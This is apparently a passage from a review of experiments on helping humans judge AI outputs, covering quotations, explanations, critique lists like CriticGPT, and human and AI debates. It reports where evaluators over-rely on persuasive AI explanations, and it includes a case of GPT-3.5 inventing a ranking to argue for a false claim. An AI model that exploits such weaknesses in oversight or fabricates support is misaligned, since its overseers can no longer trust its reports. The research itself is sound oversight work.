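Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, more often than people working alone. People did better only on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and asked people about the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, even when people had no help.

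The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
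| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Search results alone made little difference, probably because everyone, including the group with no help, could already search the web. Quotations saved people from finding the useful lines themselves. They helped when the assistant's verdict was right. They did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the assistant sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

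Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people much more accurate when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. These effects nearly canceled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly higher than with no help. The same was true of every other group that saw reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score.

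The table only weakly suggests that more evidence overloads people, because the rows also differ in the kind of evidence, and the fall from 73.3% to 69.8% wasn't statistically significant. The benefit of quotations is also somewhat uncertain. It was significant as a single comparison (p = 0.023), but Jain and colleagues compared nine groups with the same unaided group, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

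The best form of help also depends on how often the assistant is right. If the accuracy rates in the table held for other sentences, people would be more accurate with reasoning and verdicts than with quotations once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Some fuller versions did better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But people would add little to the accuracy of an assistant above that 74% threshold. If it were right 90% of the time, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts would be right about 82% of the time, so accepting every verdict would be more accurate.

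Every group with help took longer per sentence than the group without it, and people who saw only search results took the longest.

The last row of the table shows a single-round debate. People saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, with no replies between them. Accuracy was significantly lower than with quotations (p = 0.003), but not significantly lower than with no help (p = 0.37). Showing both sides prevented over-reliance on wrong verdicts, but people also gained nothing from right ones. This group saw twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some people stopped paying attention to it. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the text's length, the arguments' quality and the debate format.

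### Practice and pay

In a later wave of the same study, quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. People without help were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3%. People who saw everything, including the assistant's confidence, did worse than people without help (70.0%, p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, since many participants had done similar tasks before. Better fact-checkers may also have been more likely to come back, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Either way, the evidence helped a weaker group but not a stronger one. In the model of a five-step argument, by contrast, skilled evaluators gain the most. A quotation from a website is easy to understand, so the main skill here may be finding it, which a practiced fact-checker can do without help.

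The researchers also offered some groups double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without help, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. People who had both the bonus and the quotations scored 72.4%, not significantly better than people with the bonus alone. The bonus made unaided people more accurate on sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but people who were offered the bonus and saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. This counts against the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people over-rely on AI because checking isn't worth the effort, since the bonus gave people a reason to make that effort.

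### Three paragraphs or the full article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need a whole document to check an answer that comes from it. Their 162 participants checked details from three news articles about protecting threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had an AI write plausible errors for about 30% of the answers, including one that placed a Scottish study in Canada.

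One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw an explanation by an AI that the researchers had instructed to justify the answer, whether or not it was right. (The AI sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway.)

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
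| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Errors caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy, the share of answers people accepted and the 30% error rate. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), but people given the explanation missed more than half of the errors and scored well overall only because most of the answers were right.

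Discrimination (d′), calculated from the last two rows, is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation. The explanation therefore had little effect on how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and mostly made them more willing to accept any answer. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the share of wrong answers changed, accuracy would be:

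| Share of answers that are wrong | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 84% | 92% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 69% |

A company that tested the three formats on a very reliable AI could conclude that explanations work best, even though its reviewers would miss most of the errors. Asking the participants wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they were equally confident in all three groups, and those who saw explanations trusted the AI's answers the most.

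People judged answers almost as well with the three paragraphs as with the full article, and took 28% less time. At these speeds, a reviewer could check about 109 answers an hour instead of 79.

However, the paragraphs may not be enough for more complicated answers. Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location, from lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal. The format made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). A reviewer may need sentences from all over the article to confirm a list of four threats. People who had only the paragraphs accepted fewer lists and summaries, possibly because they rejected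 what they couldn't fully confirm.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, and all the answers came from three short articles, but it suggests that a fixed number of paragraphs is a poor rule. A reviewer may need only one sentence to check a location but most of the document to check a summary.

### Passages and explanations together

If passages make people more careful and explanations make them faster, showing both might combine the advantages. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia. The claims were written to fool people, and half were true. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, totaling nearly 1,900 words. Others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was given the same paragraphs and reached the right verdict 78% of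 the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall accuracy was 59% with only the claim, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. People worked much faster with the explanation, but when it was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed.

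People who saw both took slightly longer than people who saw only the paragraphs, and they weren't significantly more accurate. According to their written comments, they mostly based their decisions on the paragraphs, but they were less accurate than the paragraphs-only group when the AI was wrong (43% against 54%). With just 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The figures in the table imply that people who saw both were right about 77% of the time overall, which is no better than accepting every AI verdict.

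Explanations for and against the claim worked much like the single-round debate in Jain and colleagues' study. They improved accuracy when the AI's usual explanation was wrong, but lowered it when that explanation was right. GPT-3.5 could argue well for a false claim. In one case, it made up a ranking to support the claim that a baseball manager was third in career wins, but correctly ranked the manager fifth in its opposing argument. In other cases, it couldn't argue well for the wrong side and agreed with the right one, which revealed the answer, though a better model might not do this.

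The paragraphs contained everything needed to judge the claim in 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, both people and the AI were less accurate. One participant had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs but guessed that the claim was true, despite the AI's correct explanation that the evidence didn't support it. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study seem to have done the opposite and rejected answers when their evidence was incomplete, so missing evidence can mislead people in either direction.

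### Links that few people open

Chatbots often link to their sources, which gives anyone who opens the links much more evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant.

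| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Average accuracy was so low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The AI's wrong answers therefore tended to match what people already believed. Explanations again made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

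Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one only about a quarter of the time when links were available. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened a link were right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. People who opened a link also took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people were more likely to open one.

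Links raised people's confidence whether or not the AI was right. For wrong answers, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.9 with nothing added, 5.4 with links, and 5.6 with both links and an explanation. Some participants wrote that just seeing sources made an answer more believable.

People noticed errors more often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when they saw these explanations, compared with 16.7% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. This comparison rests on only three questions, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

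In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied the number of citations in a chatbot's answers. They had 303 people ask the chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. One citation increased trust significantly, but four more added little.

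Ding and colleagues measured trust but not accuracy, so this plateau can't show whether people became better at recognizing wrong answers. Some of the citations were irrelevant to the question because the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with these citations less than answers with relevant ones. But they checked the citations on only about 10% of the answers that had any, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. People with five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101 people, compared with 24 of 96 with one citation), so a longer list may lead to some checking even if it doesn't increase trust.

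### Arguments and research on hard questions

The evidence in these experiments was often easy to understand once people had read it. Recchia and colleagues used harder questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered three quarters of them correctly. Participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

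In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with the AI. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant, and neither group was more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Reading the arguments made people follow the AI less, and in an exploratory analysis, this made them more accurate when the AI was wrong. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because they trusted the AI less when it was usually right.

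Some people found the AI's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant gave the right answer although the AI had initially chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information from several replies. In another 20, the AI had supported the right answer during the conversation. A model that gave consistent but wrong answers would be harder to catch by questioning.

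The second study gave people much more time and let them search the web. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to read the AI's argument for its answer and then spend about 20 minutes researching the question. Each participant had 48 questions, or about 16 hours of research over several weeks. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

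Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by the AI to help them check its answer, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Experts thought that for each wrong answer, at least one item on the list was likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. But people with the list were right 73% of the time, no better than people without it. They did slightly worse in the first wave of participants (72% against 74%), and the second wave showed no significant difference. Many of the suggestions weren't useful, and following them took time away from other searches.

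The research moved people's beliefs toward the truth on average. In the group without the list, it roughly doubled the odds people gave the right answer. But people's beliefs would also move toward the truth if they simply became more confident in an AI that is usually right, and Recchia and colleagues report that people became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

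### Too little time or too little knowledge

Two sets of questions show different reasons why people can fail even when the evidence is available. The first is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the reading test that Michael and colleagues used for their debates. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

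Pang and colleagues first gave people 40 seconds to skim or search a text and five more seconds to answer. Participants earned a bonus of 20 cents for each right answer and averaged $1.03 for ten questions, which implies that they got about half right. Other people then read the texts without a time limit. The majority vote of three of these readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of the questions, though a single reader would probably score somewhat lower. They took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer all 20 questions about it.

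Accuracy therefore rose from 25% to about 50% in the first 45 seconds, and to about 90% with careful reading. Nobody measured accuracy in between, but the readers' own ratings give some indication of how much text they needed. For the half of the questions that most people had got wrong under time pressure, the ratings were:

| Text needed to answer | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 19% |
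| A long paragraph or two | 55% |
| At least a third of the text | 26% |

Readers often disagreed about how much text a question required, so these figures are rough. For about three quarters of the hard questions, a paragraph or two would probably be enough if someone could pick it out. People who had 45 seconds with the whole text failed mostly because they couldn't find the right passage in time or understand its context. A few well-chosen passages could help such evaluators a lot, as the three paragraphs did in Irons and colleagues' study. For the remaining quarter of the hard questions, a short selection would probably leave out something important.

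The second set is GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that people can't simply look up the answers. Skilled non-experts, highly educated in other fields, could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%.

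The non-experts had access to far more text than any evaluator could read, so a shortage of documents can't explain their low scores. They also had much more time than the people who skimmed a story for 45 seconds. But to use a page about quantum mechanics, they had to recognize that it was relevant and work out what it implied for the question, which may take years of training. On questions like these, what evaluators already know limits their accuracy well before the amount of available evidence does.

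## Experiments that give evaluators lists of possible errors

The non-experts who struggled with GPQA often didn't know what to look for. A critique can help by pointing to a particular place in an output, so the reviewer can check one claim instead of searching the whole output for an unknown flaw. Suppose an AI writes a function that should open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and the function checks whether a file's path starts with "/safedir". A reviewer could easily overlook the flaw in that line. If a critique warns that folders with similar names would also pass, the reviewer only has to test whether the function opens a file in "/safedir2".

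This example comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The AI that found the security flaw also flagged other issues in the same function, which the researchers considered exaggerated. Longer lists tend to have this problem. An AI is usually most confident in the first few errors it flags. Later flags include real errors that a short list would miss, but more of them are false alarms. Lengthening a list therefore usually raises recall (the share of real errors that the list includes) and lowers precision (the share of its flags that are right).

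### Flaws in summaries

In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws, with no time limit, in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight AI critiques, with the ones the AI rated most helpful at the top, and could adopt any of them with a click.

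People given a list of critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They adopted about as many critiques from the list as people working alone found in total, and wrote about half as many of their own. For AI-written summaries, people found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with critiques and 54% without.

To test whether people had simply accepted false critiques, Saunders and colleagues asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary. The writers then checked whether evaluators had found it and whether the other flaws the evaluators reported were valid.

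| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws reported per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The list added about two valid flaws for every invalid one, but most evaluators still missed the hidden flaw.

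An earlier version of the experiment compared three list lengths. People reported 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each condition. The first four critiques added 0.32 flaws and the next four added 0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign of a plateau or overload up to eight critiques, but these figures include invalid flaws.

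A list of eight critiques may describe fewer than eight flaws. The AI wrote five different critiques of one summary, all about its use of "principals" where it should have said "principles". Two of the five suggested the wrong correction.

Finding more flaws didn't clearly lead to better judgments. When people chose the better of two summaries, critiques written by humans made them significantly more accurate, but the improvement from AI critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

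### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticize code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe each bug. They then trained the model on people's ratings of its critiques.

They could also control how long the critiques were. A search procedure made CriticGPT quote a piece of code, comment on it, and then move on to another piece. It produced 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

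quality score + length bonus × number of comments

The quality score came from another model that predicted how highly people would rate the critique. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers used four bonus settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique.

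Longer critiques missed fewer serious bugs but contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which length would be best for training AI models on people's ratings. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings for each length, which was too expensive.

In another experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit, delete or add comments. Other contractors then rated the results.

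| Who wrote the critique | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

People often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mostly filtered the AI's list. This was still useful, because people with CriticGPT were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at the same rate of false alarms. People working alone took a median of about 50 minutes per program, so they were not rushing.

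These ratings measure the quality of a critique, not whether someone would correctly accept or reject the program. In a separate test, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs worked, without running the code. AI critiques didn't significantly help them, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs in these harder programs either, and a list can make checking easier only if it includes the decisive error.

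### Lists that replace a search

An incomplete list can also discourage people from looking further. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted problems, such as a conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Some started with no list, some with a list written by ChatGPT, and others with a complete and correct list that the researchers told them was automatically generated.

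ChatGPT's lists included 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who received them kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. But their final reviews contained a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as reviews by developers without a list. If they had searched as well as the developers without a list, and their finds had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, their reviews would have contained about 71%. Instead, they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had flagged. They reported more issues overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

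Developers given the complete list usually reported every planted problem, but they still saved no time because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's list only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. Reviewers may not like this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish company, developers generally preferred seeing an AI review at the start to asking an AI for help when they wanted it, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

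### When an extra flag stops paying

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later OpenAI code reviewer, gives a formula for deciding whether a flag is worth showing. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, S the time saved by catching a real error, V the time needed to check the flag, and F the additional time wasted by a false alarm. The average benefit is:

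pS − V − (1 − p)F

This is positive if p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes to check the errors an AI has flagged, and each flag takes three minutes, so the reviewer can check ten. Catching a real error saves 15 minutes of repairs, and a false alarm wastes another three minutes in discussion with the programmer. A flag is then worth checking if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The AI puts its most certain flag first, and each flag after that is 10 percentage points less likely to be right than the one before it.

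| Flag | Chance it is right | Minutes gained by checking it | Total gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 85% | 9.3 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 7.5 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 65% | 5.7 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 55% | 3.9 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 45% | 2.1 | 39.6 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.3 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 25% | −1.5 | 38.4 |
| 9 | 15% | −3.3 | 35.1 |
| 10 | 5% | −5.1 | 30.0 |

The reviewer should stop after seven flags because the last three would add, on average, only 0.45 real errors and 2.55 false alarms. A designer who looked only at the precision of the whole list, which is 50% and so above one in three, would wrongly conclude that all ten flags were worth checking.

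A reviewer who can find errors without the list may do better to stop checking flags even earlier. If three minutes of searching has a 40% chance of finding an error that isn't on the list, it gains three minutes on average, which is more than checking the sixth flag gains. A reviewer who checks five flags and searches for the remaining 15 minutes then finds 5.75 real errors on average, compared with five from checking all ten flags.

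The stopping point also depends on how serious the errors are. If a missed error would take two hours to repair, even the tenth flag is only just worth checking. But if a flag concerns a typo that would take two minutes to fix later, spending three minutes checking it is a waste, even if the flag is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because they expected people to stop using a noisy tool. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% of developers reported that AI reviewers made too many comments, and 53% that the comments were too wordy or complex.

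Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) give real figures for extra flags in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*. They used an AI to flag scenes in AI-generated video ads where the product looked wrong. They tested two settings on 120 scenes, 29 of which had defects according to people who hadn't seen the flags.

| Setting | Flags | Real defects found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
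| Cautious | 21 | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| Thorough | 56 | 26 | 30 | 46% |
| Extra flags | 35 | 11 | 24 | 31% |

(The number of cautious flags and the last row are calculated from the published figures.) With the costs in the worked example, the extra flags would do slightly more harm than good. Agarwaal and colleagues chose the thorough setting anyway, because a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click, while a missed defect may reach customers. But deciding whether to reject a flag may take longer than the click itself.

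### More errors reported, but not always more accurately

The flags greatly changed what reviewers reported. On 60 ads, most reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when they saw the flags. Two people who later reviewed the same ads without flags marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of them had reviewed the ads with flags two weeks earlier, and that person's figure fell from 57% to 19%.

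Reviews with flags took a median of 4.1 minutes, compared with 2.9 without. But the extra time doesn't seem to explain the difference, since reviewers marked only 35% of scenes even in the reviews without flags that lasted at least 4.1 minutes. The flags may have kept reviewers' attention from fading. One reviewer working without flags marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, but showed no such decline with flags.

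Nobody had independently labeled these ads, so the extra marks could reflect real defects or over-reliance on the AI. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags, although only 46% of product flags in the 120-scene test were right. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewed ads probably contained more defects.

Long lists are especially risky if a single error is enough to reject an output. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance of mistaking each false alarm for a real error, independently of the others. The evaluator would reject 10% of flawless outputs with one flag each, 41% with five flags and 65% with ten. Agarwaal and colleagues' rules rejected an ad if the product was wrong in any scene. On their own, these rules would have rejected 117 of 120 ads, but people could overrule them.

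Giving evaluators the same list may also make them agree more without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a scientific paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This comparison covered only one paper, so the closer agreement could be due to chance.

Checking a flag can take much longer in expert work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism.

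The AI reviewers in that study could make at most five criticisms per paper. They made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Combining lists from several AIs would produce a lot of repetition, since pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

The best way to shorten a list may depend on the kinds of flags in it as well as their order. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined flags on papers without inserted errors. A panel judged that 30% of leading AI systems' mathematical flags on astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Instructions that cut one system's list from 131 flags to 69 reduced its false alarms only from 12 to 9, so the shorter list was less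 precise (87%, down from 91%). The instructions had mostly removed general criticisms, which were usually right.

Precision is also hard to measure when nobody knows all the real errors. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) counted any AI comment that no human reviewer had made as a false alarm. By that measure, the AI tended to raise more false alarms on papers where it recovered more of the human reviewers' comments. But in the study of *Nature* papers, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and some of those criticisms were valid.

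Another AI could check a critique before a person relies on it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on math questions from China's university entrance exam. They were right 53% of the time when they assessed an AI's answers and 56% of the time when they assessed an AI's critiques of answers. This improvement is small and could be due to chance. An AI that checks another AI's critique may also make the same mistakes as the other AI.

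## Experiments with human judges of debates

A critique may be wrong, and a reviewer who knows little about the subject can't always tell. In a debate, the other side can answer the critique. Each further round gives the judge more to read, so debates are another way to test how the amount of evidence affects accuracy. In two early experiments, people judged no better with a debate than without one.

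### One and two rounds

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions from the QuALITY reading test. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the right or wrong answers the researchers assigned them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and could all skim or search the whole story during that time. For some questions they also saw the quotations for both answers, and for others both the quotations and the arguments.

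The table splits the questions by who had found the wrong answer tempting in earlier tests: people who skimmed the story, people who read it carefully, or both.

| Wrong answer tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Skimmers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

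Quotations raised judges' accuracy on all three kinds of question, and adding arguments did not raise it further. Many judges probably didn't read the arguments. Judges took a median of 54 seconds with quotations alone and 57 seconds with both quotations and arguments, although two arguments could add about 170 words. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges reported that they ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them. But judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than judges who didn't.

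For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose its answer rose by 1.2 percentage points. Each extra quotation raised the share by 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so favoring the longer one didn't help judges choose the right answer.

Parrish and colleagues doubted that the time limit explained the result, because they had seen almost no difference between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. They thought it more likely that the debate was too short. The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the flaws in them.

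Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten writers rebutted the original arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the rebuttals. They had up to five minutes for each verdict, could again consult the story, and could abstain. For comparison, they also judged questions with only the quotations from each round. Halfway through, the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid off for judges who were less than 75% sure, rather than less than 60%.

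| | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, abstain below 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Quotations only, abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Arguments, abstain below 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Quotations only, abstain below 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The rise from 60.6% to 64.7% is weak evidence that the second round helped, because accuracy rose almost as much when judges saw no arguments. Most of the rise came from judges abstaining less often. Excluding abstentions, the share of correct verdicts went from about 82% to 83% both with and without arguments.

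Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing debate length with people, because the same judges answered the same questions after one round and after two. It suggests a plateau. Poor rebuttals don't seem to explain it, since at least 85% of those the researchers checked clearly responded to the opposing argument. But as in Oskamp's case study, people who have already given an answer may stick to it. The judges could also spend five minutes looking for the answer in the story, so they may not have needed the debate. Similarly, the judges in Jain and colleagues' one-round debates, who also gained nothing, could search the web.

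### Debates that last until the judge stops them

Michael and colleagues, by contrast, hid the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| | Sessions | Average rounds | Share of story quoted | Accuracy | Bits gained per round |
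|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 3.5% | 84% | 0.09 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 74% | 0.01 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 1.7% | 78% | 0.00 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 2.6% | 80% | 0.01 |

(The share of the story quoted in the AI sessions is calculated from the average number of rounds and the new quotations per round.)

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so the two conditions had a somewhat different mix of judges. The difference remained only just significant when they adjusted for this (p = 0.049).

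Judges of human consultancies saw the largest share of the story but were the least accurate. They had no opponent to supply the quotations that a dishonest consultant left out. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. As a partial remedy, participants suggested in their feedback sessions that judges ask the consultant for passages from parts of the story that hadn't come up yet, or even from random places.

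The last column of the table is calculated from the judge's stated probability for the right answer. Going from 50% to certainty gains one bit, and going from 50% to 90% gains 0.85 bits, but going from 50% to 10% loses 2.3 bits. Three right verdicts and one wrong one, all at 90% confidence, therefore total only about 0.2 bits. Judges of human consultancies were right about three times out of four, so their gain was near zero mostly because they were overconfident when wrong. Their calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.11 in human debates.

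GPT-4 was much worse than people at presenting evidence. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. The AI debates ran a round longer on average but revealed only half as much of the story, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much evidence a judge has seen.

### Stopping too early

Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every time they continued the debate. This penalty was small enough that a well-calibrated judge who was 90% sure would benefit from another round if it raised their confidence to 92%. Even so, 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates came after a single round, before either debater had replied to the other. Another 8% came immediately after the judge switched sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's new reasoning.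 Michael and colleagues suspect that judges also wanted to avoid the time and effort of another round, and suggest requiring one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

This is a sensible precaution, but the 25% doesn't prove that early stopping lowers accuracy. Judges got only about 25 human debates wrong, so the 25% is about six debates. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, early stopping would have made no difference.

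Other mistakes suggest that more rounds could help in some debates and harm in others. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and another round would have offered another chance to do so. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, which could happen more often in a longer transcript. (A debate could have several kinds of mistake.)

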